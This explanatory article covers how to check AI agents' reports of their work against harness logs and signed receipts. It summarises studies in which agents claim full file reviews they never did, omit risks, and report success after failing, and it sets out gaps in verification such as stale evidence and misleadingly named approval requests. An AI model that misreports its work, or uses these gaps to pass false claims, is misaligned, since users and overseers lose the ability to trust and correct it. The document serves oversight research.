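# Verifying what AI agents report: externally attested facts and unsupported claims

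## What records exist of an AI agent's work besides its own report?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software, for example to open files, run commands, send messages or book flights. When it stops, it usually writes a short account of what it has done, called the agent report. Many users read little else about the work, and the report can mislead them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that when coding agents skipped files in a review, they claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap in 80.4% of runs.

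Verifying an agent's report means checking it against evidence from outside the report. A verifier, either a program or a person, splits the report into individually checkable claims and compares each one with the records of the run. A record is an entry that software or a person stores about an event when it happens.

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a payments program sometimes refunds the wrong amount, and to repair it. The program has 40 files, and the refund calculation sits in one named refund.py. Some time later the agent reports:

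1. "I read all 40 files."
2. "I changed only refund.py."
3. "All tests pass."
4. "I pushed the change."
5. "Alice approved it."
6. "The cause was a rounding error, so the fix is safe."

In programming, a test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the correct one. Pushing a change means sending it to the code host, the service that stores the team's shared copy of the program. The developer, a colleague of Alice's, did not watch any of the work.

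### The model, the tool call and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool ("read file") and supplies its arguments (the name of the file). The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, runs the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another call, or a final message if it has finished.

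People use the word "harness" loosely, and *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) tries to define it with four conditions. A harness runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; it gives the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself; it determines what enters and leaves the model's context, the text the model can see at one time; and it has at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a limit or an automatic check. The paper lists an auditable record of what happened as a common component, but not as one of the four conditions. Most harnesses keep a log, but one that kept none could still meet the definition, and its users would have very little to check a report against.

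An agent's report can be checked because the model writes it while the harness runs the commands. The model can write "I ran the tests" whether or not any command ran, but an honest harness logs a command only when it has handled one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) bases a verification scheme on this separation, in which the harness runs the call, stores a signed entry about it, and only then passes the output to the model. The operator is the party that runs the agent and its software, including the harness. It may be the developer's own employer or an outside company that sells the agent's services, and in either case it usually controls the log.

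### What a run leaves behind

A finished run can leave behind the agent's report, a log of its tool calls, the final state of whatever it worked on, and records held by outside services.

The report is the shortest record of an agent's work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Many agents also write a plan before they start. The plan may help a reader follow the work, but it comes from the same model as the report, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the agent did any of the work.

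The log is the harness's list of the tool calls it ran, with their arguments and results. A fuller version is called a transcript, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the complete record of an attempt, including the model's outputs, reasoning and tool calls. A verifier has to separate the calls and results, which the harness recorded, from the reasoning and messages in between, which the model wrote. The model's text is not stronger evidence because it appears in the same file as the calls.

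To tell from a log whether an agent read a file, a verifier needs a rule for what counts as reading. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched when a tool's output includes at least one line found in no other file of the task. A search that returns such a line counts, but a command that only names the file does not. The rule is lenient, since an agent that saw one line out of three hundred passes, so they separately measure what share of all lines the agent saw. They also had to collect logs from several places, because some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, further copies of a model with their own sessions, and the products under test stored those sessions in different ways. A verifier who looked only at the main log would conclude that nobody had opened files that a subagent had read.

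The final state is the condition of the agent's environment when it finishes, such as the files on the disk or the rows in a database. Anthropic calls this the outcome. In its example, a booking agent ends with the words "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A verifier with access can inspect the final state directly, but that state contains little record of how it came about. The text of a correct refund.py does not show who corrected it or when. Reading a file does not change its text, so the contents of the 40 files could not show whether the agent had read them.

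When an agent pushes code, charges a card or sends an email, an outside service receives the request and can keep its own record of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that lets the agent's owner check such records later. The service checks whether the agent has permission, then performs or refuses the action. It writes a record of what it did, encrypts the record so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log. A signed record of one action or decision is called a receipt, and the party that observes the event and signs is the attester. If the reporting agent can neither control nor imitate the attester, the receipt is an external attestation.

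Receipts can also cover work that never leaves the operator's premises. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which every tool call goes first to a signing service that the agent cannot control. Important calls then run on a separate machine, which reports the result directly to the signing service. The log also includes connection records from proxies that monitor network traffic, and approvals from named people. A claim that the tests passed can be checked against an entry with the exact test command and a result from the separate machine. A claim that somebody approved a request can be checked against three linked entries: the request for approval, the person's answer, and the call in question. Results submitted by the agent's own process go into the same log under a different label, because the agent is still their only source.

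### Kinds of claim

Which of these records can help depends on the type of claim the agent made. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted just over 20,000 claims from real reports into three types. Action claims, that the agent did something ("I read all 40 files", "I pushed the change"), made up 62.7%. Outcome claims, that some state now holds ("all tests pass"), made up 32.0%. The other 5.3% were non-action claims, that the agent did not do something.

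To check a claim that the agent did something, the verifier looks for a matching log entry. One agent in that study reported having posted a review comment, and its log contained a single command that posts review comments. "I read all 40 files" needs forty such matches. To check a claim that the agent did not do something, the verifier has to go through every entry, because any entry that touches the thing in question counts against the claim. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) confirms that a call was made by searching the entries cited for it, and confirms that a call was not made by searching every recorded call. "I changed only refund.py" combines both kinds of claim, since it means that the agent changed that file and changed no other.

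Outcome claims are harder to check, since a log of actions may not show the resulting state. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of a report containing the sentence "All tests pass." The log held twelve reads and commands, but every command was a text search through the test files, and no test had run. To check such a claim, the verifier must either inspect the state or find the action that tested it. "Alice approved it" also fits best as an outcome claim, because it concerns another person's act and the agent is asserting that an approval now exists.

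Two more kinds of claim are needed, one for what an agent concludes and one for what it thinks of its work. Basu classifies claims by how the agent could know them, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. "Alice sent you 3 emails" can come straight from a mail tool's output. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference from the emails, and his checker can confirm that the emails exist but not that the conclusion follows from them. "No emails were found" is a claim of absence about what a tool returned, whereas a non-action claim is about what the agent refrained from doing. He calls claims with no tool evidence ungrounded, and his checker flags them as unverifiable.

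The two classifications are independent. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim whatever its source, but an agent may have copied it from the output of a test run or guessed it from reading the code, and the wording would be the same either way.

A judgement is an evaluation, such as "the code is clean", "the risk is acceptable" or "the fix is safe". Its truth depends on a standard as well as on facts, and no log contains the standard. The sixth sentence of the example uses "so" to join an inference (the cause was a rounding error) to a judgement (the fix is safe), and a verifier has to separate them.

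### Hashes, signatures and logs

Receipts rest on a few cryptographic tools, and the argument about what they prove needs them by name.

A **hash** is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. A record can therefore store a file's hash instead of the file, and a verifier who later obtains the file can use the hash to check whether it is the same one.

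A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only the holder of the private key can sign, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

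An **HMAC** is a checksum computed from a message and a secret key. The sender hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the key together with the result. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. According to NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), a match assures the receiver that the sender belongs to the group that shares the key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can therefore also make one, which is not true of a digital signature. Basu's receipts carry HMACs made with a key that is available to the harness but never to the model, while the receipts in *Notarized Agents* carry digital signatures by the outside service.

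A **hash chain** is a list in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Hiding the change requires recomputing every later entry, which someone who controls the whole list can do. The chain therefore protects old entries only against people who cannot also replace the latest hash, for instance because others already have a copy of it.

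A **Merkle log** arranges the hashes as a tree. The log's software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records. An **inclusion proof** shows that one record is in the log without revealing the others. It consists of the few neighbouring hashes that a verifier needs to recompute the root.

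With eight records, the proof for the third consists of three hashes, one each for the fourth record, the first pair, and the last four records together. The number of hashes grows as the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, so a log of a million records needs only 20 per proof. Ghosh takes the format from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

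### The records of the example run

For the refund repair, the developer can obtain the following.

| Time | What the record contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| During the run | 31 files opened | Harness log |
| 14:02 | A test run that passed | Receipt signed by a separate test service |
| 14:10 | A further edit to refund.py | Harness log |
| 14:12 | The push, with a list of changed files on which refund.py is the only entry | Receipt signed by the code host |

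The agent has no access to the signing keys of the test service or the code host. The operator controls the harness log. Neither the harness nor any outside service has a record of an approval by Alice.

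## How often do agents' reports depart from what the agents did?

An agent's report can differ from what the agent did in three ways. An omission leaves out something that the agent did, found or failed to do. An overclaim describes work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. A false success is a claim of completion that the final state of the environment contradicts.

In the refund repair, the harness log lists only 31 opened files, so "I read all 40 files" is an overclaim if the log is complete. The report also omits the edit to refund.py at 14:10, eight minutes after the recorded test run. If the program still refunded the wrong amount after the repair, the report would also be a false success, even if every sentence about files and commands were true.

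An agent's report can depart from what the agent did without any intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compare a report with the transcript and make no inference about why the two differ. *MCAIR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect false completion reports from a model's internal activity, also defines them as a mismatch between the report and the recorded run, whether or not the model knows the report is false. Under that definition, an agent that used a web search when the user had asked for something else still reports faithfully if it clearly discloses the change.

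### Overclaims in file reviews

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to find out what agents report when a job is long but feasible. In two of the tasks, the agent reviews documents, vetting 240 mathematical proofs in one and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan in the other. The other three tasks use code. The agent audits the security of 100 files, reviews 100 infrastructure files, and reviews 221 files to decide whether a payments program is ready for release. Each prompt asks for a one-page brief and an account of how the agent scoped its review. No prompt tells the agent to cheat or conceal anything. Every task fits within the context of every proprietary model tested, with the largest task filling 76% of the smallest context among them.

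Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line products. The other four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A program used each transcript to identify the files the agent had touched. The rule was lenient, and one distinctive line was enough to count a file as touched. For every run that missed a file, a language model read the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the agent had admitted the omission in its report.

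| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Agent missed files and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The agents thus left 67.9% of the reviews incomplete. The last two rows are the misleading reports, which make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. When the judging model judged each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of its disagreements were about whether a misleading report contained an explicit claim or only an omission.

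Some overclaims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 modules and claimed to have read all 221, "not a sample". The silent omissions are harder to notice. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not show the model its text, and the agent had never opened 85 of them.

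All the models misled in most of their incomplete runs, but in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and stayed silent about the review being partial in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent but overclaimed in 59.0%. That was the lowest misleading rate of any model, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were not reliably more honest about a partial review.

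To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to spot. But unlike readers of the overclaiming reports, readers of these reports knew that the review was partial and had a reason to look again.

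Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. Even when all the evidence for a defect had reached the agent, the report mentioned the defect only 83.2% of the time. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

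Splitting the work among several agents improved coverage. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the instructions required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and raised the share of planted defects that the agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, these figures still imply a fall in misleading reports, from about 276 to about 183 per 600 runs. But a user of subagents would rarely be warned when a review was incomplete.

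Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task, because a grader who sees only the summary may prefer a convincing one to one that admits a gap. Their experiment does not test this explanation. They cite OpenAI, which attributed similar false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

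These rates can't be assumed to hold for agent work in general, because the benchmark has only five tasks, the researchers refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce misreporting. The results still show that current agents often misreport their work on a demanding review without pressure to do so.

### What reports leave out

Every useful report is shorter than the work it describes, so some omission is inevitable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much in the developer sessions they studied, which come from a public collection called SWE-chat. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, and defined omission as the share of actions left without a match:

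omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is because reports make far fewer claims than agents take actions. With the median of 59 actions and four claims, omission cannot fall below 0.93 even if every claim matches a different action. The matching rule also counts a summary such as "I read all 40 files" as a reference to one action, although it tells the reader about dozens. The measure therefore describes how compressed a report is, and a high value does not mean the report is dishonest. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

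They also tested how much of the log a reader could rebuild. They gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They then scored the list against the log with F1, which falls when the list omits real actions or includes false ones. A perfect list scores 1. The mean over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, from which they concluded that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log.

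A supervisor rarely needs the whole log and may care only about failures, workarounds and remaining risks. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether reports convey that kind of information. Their agents worked through 37 real software problems in four stages: investigate, repair, test, and assess the remaining risk. At each stage, a language model wrote questions based on facts from the full record of the run. The same model, starting afresh each time, then tried to answer the questions, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record.

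On 4,799 questions, the model scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. The second score is high partly because the researchers dropped questions that nobody could answer from the record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they had information that was missing from their reports. The gap between the reports and the full record did not come only from failed work, since it was still 34.8 points for the 30 problems that the agents had verifiably fixed by the last stage.

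One agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, discovered that its fix could cause a server error on some sites if a user changed their password and then visited from another device. The agent's reports did not convey this condition, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to ask about it.

More often, the reports mentioned the relevant matter but gave too little detail. Two human annotators attributed 55.4% and 59.2% of the gap to such cases. Xu and colleagues found that adding a bare mention of a fact to a report did not help the reader answer questions about it, but adding evidence did. Rewriting the reports with access to the full record raised scores by about eight points, even though the total length stayed about the same.

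A model wrote the questions, and many concerned details that a busy supervisor might not want. However, the gap was still about 36 points on the questions that both this model and a second one labelled relevant to supervision, in a sample that each model labelled. A verifier that checks only the sentences in a report would find none of this missing information, because the report contains no claim about a risk it omits.

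### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

When an agent departs from its stated plan, its report may match either the plan or what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each session's plan, log and report into sequences of action types. They compared these sequences in pairs by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order.

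Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so the agent's divergence from the plan is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. If its report describes all three steps, then all of the reported steps are in the plan, but only two-thirds are in the log. The "repair index" is the difference between these two proportions, 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

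Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The index was positive in 38.7% of sessions and rose as agents diverged further from their plans. Reports tracked the log when agents had followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plan when agents had largely abandoned it.

Part of that rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan also occur in the log, so the index cannot be positive. Its highest possible value increases as the log departs from the plan. The researchers adjusted for sequence length, but that does not remove this effect. Their result is good evidence that some reports describe the plan instead of the work, but weaker evidence of how strongly abandoning a plan causes this.

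In one of the study's hand-checked examples, an agent wrote "All tests pass" when no test runner had run. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. A third reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into the shared copy), but had only run commands that inspect existing work. Other reports gave totals, such as "modified 39 files", that nothing in the log could confirm. The study provides no usable rate for such claims, because the language model that judged them agreed poorly with human readers of the same logs.

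### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. The main data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. In one case, an airline agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained neither the change nor the refund.

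Eight families of models had produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels. False successes, in which the agent claimed success, made up 45% of the 393 airline failures and 47% of the 895 retail failures, but only 3% of the 442 telecom failures, where the simulated customer could also check the result. About a fifth of all failures fitted both labels or neither.

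A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Some of its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani could identify their claims without interpreting prose. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent had written "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The figure also excludes agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, and runs that stopped without writing a status.

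Both rates are shares of failed runs, but a reader who receives a claim of success does not know whether the run failed. The reader needs to know what share of such claims are false, which depends heavily on how often agents succeed. In the AppWorld runs, agents wrote "success" about 2,000 times, and about 71% of those statements were false. In tau2-bench, agents falsely claimed success 616 times and actually succeeded 8,146 times. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of the claims were false, excluding the failures that Advani could not classify.

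Claims of completion deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In several of the false reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described the output of a finished program that differed from every version it had run. In the refund repair, the agent also edited refund.py after its last recorded test, so no recorded test covers the final version.

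Many false claims start from work the agent really did, so a report's conclusion can be wrong even when every action it describes matches the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it collected, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, and the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally.

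### What developers notice, and what each rate counts

In the largest count, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 and classed 22.58% of them as inaccurate self-reporting. Typically the agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong.

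The 22.58% is a share of the episodes and does not directly measure what share of sessions or reports were inaccurate. The method also misses any false report that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment. A developer can see at once that a button does not work, but would seldom discover that the agent had skipped nine files. Overclaims of the kind OverclaimBench measures are therefore probably rare in these complaints, even if they are common in the reports.

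Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The increase in share was not statistically significant within either group they compared, code editor sessions or command-line sessions.

The main rates have different denominators, and cannot be ranked or averaged.

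| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 774 file reviews in which the agent missed a file | 80.4% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that no claim refers to | Logged actions, averaged over 5,115 sessions | 90.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Score of a reader who has only the reports | 4,799 questions about 37 tasks | 52.0% |
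| Advani, tau2-bench | False successes | 393 airline failures; 895 retail failures | 45%; 47% |
| Advani, AppWorld | False successes | 1,879 failures with an explicit status | 75.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% |

The two studies of real developers also overlap, because Tang and colleagues drew 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Both studies cover people who chose to make their sessions public, so they can't show how often agents misreport work inside private companies.

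## What does a signed record prove, and what does it leave open?

In the refund repair, the developer has a receipt for a test run that passed at 14:02, and the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report. The developer can easily check the receipt's signature, but showing that the agent's claim is true takes several more steps, any of which can fail even if the signature is valid.

To check a digital signature, a verifier needs the bytes of the record, the signature and the signer's public key. If the check succeeds and nobody can forge signatures without the private key, then a holder of that private key signed exactly these bytes, and they have not changed since. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a receipt format and states that a valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the record, "and nothing more".

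To conclude from the 14:02 receipt that all tests pass, the developer also has to accept that:

- the key belongs to the test service, and nobody else has used it;
- the service recorded the run correctly;
- the command it ran really was the team's test suite;
- the code it tested is the code that the agent left behind.

Concluding that the refund bug is fixed requires another premise, that the tests would have failed if the program still refunded the wrong amount.

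A receipt may include a public key, but Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, explains why a verifier has to get the key from a source outside the receipt. A forger can generate a new pair of keys, sign an invented record with the private key and include the public one, and the signature will be valid. Farley considers such a signature worse than none because it gives false assurance. A thief who obtains the real private key can do even more damage. Sahu notes that the thief could write a well-formed log of events that never happened, or edit an old log and sign it again. Even if the key is genuine and well guarded, the verifier still needs to know who holds it, which the next section covers.

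### The fields of a tool receipt

In Basu's scheme, the harness makes a receipt for every tool call. His example is a search of a mailbox.

| Field | Content in the example | In the printed signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | email_search | Yes |
| input_hash | Hash of the arguments sent to the tool | Yes |
| output_hash | Hash of the tool's raw output | Yes |
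| result_count | 3 | No |
| facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| timestamp_ms | Time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | Yes |
| duration_ms | 150 | No |

Basu gives this formula for the last field, the signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

The bars join the values into one string. Although Basu calls the result a signature, it is an HMAC.

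The identifier and tool name help a verifier catch a report of a call that never ran, since the model cannot make a valid receipt for it. A verifier who has the arguments can use the input hash to confirm that the tool received them. But the hash doesn't reliably hide the arguments from anyone else, because someone who suspects that the agent searched for "Alice" can hash that search and compare the two hashes. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) therefore allows a keyed hash for easily guessed values, such as amounts of money.

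The harness extracts the result count and the facts from the tool's output, and Basu's checker uses them to test sentences such as "Alice sent you 3 emails". The signature formula printed in his paper includes neither the count nor the facts, so someone who could edit the stored receipts, but had no key, could change the 3 to a 5 and the HMAC would still match. This contradicts Basu's statement that changing the count would invalidate the signature, though his software may sign more fields than the printed formula shows.

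A verifier with the raw output can check the stored count and facts even though the HMAC does not cover them. It hashes the output and compares the hash with output_hash, which the HMAC covers. If they match, the verifier has the same output the harness received and can rerun the extraction. Because the extraction is deterministic, this should reproduce the original count and facts, and the verifier can discard any stored values that differ. Without the raw output, the verifier cannot tell whether these two fields, which it needs most, have been changed.

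Some formats leave fields unsigned on purpose. Sahu's format permits extra fields that the signature does not cover, although the hash chain protects them once the next receipt exists. Toraman's format requires verifiers to reject any receipt with an unknown field. A verifier therefore has to check whether the signature covers a field before relying on it.

An HMAC is also of limited use when the developer wants to convince somebody else. Suppose a customer disputes what the agent did and asks for proof. The customer needs the key to check the receipt, but the developer has the same key and could have made the whole receipt that morning. HMACs are adequate for Basu's purpose, which is to catch a model that has no access to the key. They don't settle a dispute between people who distrust one another, for which a digital signature is better suited.

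Ghosh shows how an outsider can still use an HMAC if it is part of a digitally signed log. For each call, the signing service computes an HMAC of the tool's name and arguments under a fresh random key and records it in the log. It gives the key only to the agent. The agent can later reveal the key and arguments of one call without exposing the arguments of any other. The receiver can then recompute the HMAC and compare it with the one in the log. Knowing the key doesn't help anyone cheat, because the service has already signed the log containing the HMAC.

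### What the draft standards disclaim

Sahu, Farley and Toraman published their formats as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months and, according to the notice at its head, should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF lists Toraman's draft as an individual document with no publication stream. Like the other drafts on agent receipts discussed here, it is a proposal. Sahu and Farley seek only informational status for their drafts, not adoption as standards.

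Toraman's draft gives the most detailed account of what a receipt leaves open. It builds on SCITT, an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in logs that outsiders can check. According to Toraman, a receipt attests that nobody has altered the record since the issuer signed it and that the signature covers the recorded fields. It does not show that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that the policy applied to the action was adequate, or that the named approver authorised the action. It also does not show that the action was correct or safe, that the action had any effect in the world, or that the agent did nothing outside the monitored system.

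In the June 2026 version, Toraman described receipts as records of what an agent "did". The August version uses the more cautious phrase "was recorded as doing". In July, reviewers on the SCITT mailing list had pointed out that "real-world outcome" covered three different claims. If an agent tells a factory machine to move an object, the claims are that a named person approved the command beforehand, that the machine's controller reported success, and that the object moved. Each can be false while the others are true. Toraman does not accept motor data as an observation of the object, because a motor may turn and its controller may report success although the gripper never held the object.

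These disclaimers hold whatever the status of the drafts, because they follow from what a signature is, but the rules in a draft protect nobody until software enforces them. Toraman built five receipts that broke the August rules and ran each through five verification programs, and all 25 checks returned "valid". One receipt was for a wire transfer that the issuer had rated critical. One of its fields marked the action as a simulation, while two others marked it as executed and not sandboxed. In a dispute, one side could present the same signed receipt as proof of a payment and the other as proof of a rehearsal. Toraman has not published the scripts for this test, so others cannot simply rerun it. The agreement among the five programs is also weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because three of them are translations of a fourth.

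### Permission, attempt and outcome

Many receipts record a decision made before the requested action happens. In Farley's format, a gateway checks an agent's request against a policy and signs its decision to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for approval. An "allow" receipt shows that the agent had permission to run the tool, but not that the tool ran.

Farley warns that a reviewer reading such a set of receipts may wrongly conclude that an action happened because the gateway allowed it, or that the gateway blocked it because there is no receipt of its execution. A second receipt, issued after the tool returns, fixes this by linking the decision to the observed result. In the refund repair, the 14:12 receipt supports the claim "I pushed the change" because it records the push itself and the files that changed. A receipt that the code host signed when it authorised the push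 would not be enough to support that claim.

The existence of a signed record can be weak evidence that an action took place, because the record may document a refusal, block, error or timeout. Mih (2026), in *Agent Action Capsules*, calls for recording these outcomes as well as completed actions, because a log containing only successes can't show that the controls ever stopped anything. A verifier has to read the outcome of each record before counting it in the agent's favour.

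In Toraman's format, "executed" means that the monitoring software sent the action on or attempted it, so the receiving system may still have rejected it. Sahu's receipts include a field for whether the action succeeded, and so do those in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026). The calling party can also sign the XAIP receipts, which makes it harder for one party to invent a record alone. But the success field still contains what the signers recorded, and they may have judged an action successful only because a server replied.

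A sensor in the operating system can record that a program tried to connect to a particular website, but the connection may then have failed, so Ghosh's verifier does not treat the attempt as proof that the agent reached the site. A network proxy that counts completed connections gives better evidence. If a website answers with an error page, the agent did reach it, but the record of the call shows only that the call failed, so the verifier can't prove the agent's true claim from that record.

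A completed action can also fail to achieve its purpose. One of the agents described earlier successfully pushed a branch and reported "Done", but had pushed it to the wrong place. A signed receipt for that push would have been accurate, but the pull request would still have been out of date.

### A named approver

Suppose the harness log in the refund repair had used Toraman's format and contained the entry "approved by: Alice". That entry would not confirm the agent's fifth claim, because the approver is only text that the issuer of the receipt supplies. A receipt naming someone who never held a key passes the same checks as one naming the real approver. The times don't confirm the approval either, because the issuer chooses both the time of the approval and the time of the record, and the format doesn't require the approval to come before the action.

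Better evidence would be a separate record that Alice signed with her own key and that is tied to this particular change. The link to the change matters because agents can choose misleading names for their requests. In an early version of Ghosh's protocol, an agent could request permission to read a file, name the request "refund-81-approved" and have a person approve it. The protocol then accepted the claim that the person had approved "refund-81-approved". The current version requires the approval, the request it answers and the underlying call together, and reports which tool the person approved. It can also compare the details, so an approval for a $5 refund will not support a request for $50.

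Even this shows only that somebody used Alice's key to approve this change, not that Alice held the device at the time or read what was on the screen.

### Past events and present states

The receipt from the test service supports the claim that the tests passed at 14:02. It doesn't establish that all tests pass now, because the agent edited refund.py at 14:10. That edit may have corrected a comment or broken the refund calculation, and the receipt can't show which.

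Evidence is stale when it is a true record of an event whose result something later may have undone. Ghosh tested the protocol on 712 false messages, and it accepted ten, all of which used stale evidence. A test suite had passed, the code had changed and the suite had then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. The signatures and records were all genuine. Claims in the protocol state only that an event happened, and the sender chooses which records to attach, so a receiver who saw only the pass could not learn of the later failure.

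Timestamps are weak evidence of when an event happened. Sahu and Toraman both stress that the time in a receipt is whatever the signer's clock showed or whatever the signer chose to write. In the refund repair, the test service recorded the test run at 14:02, and the operator's harness recorded the edit at 14:10. If the harness clock ran ten minutes fast, the edit came before the test run, and the receipt may cover the final code. An independent timestamp would show that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the event took place.

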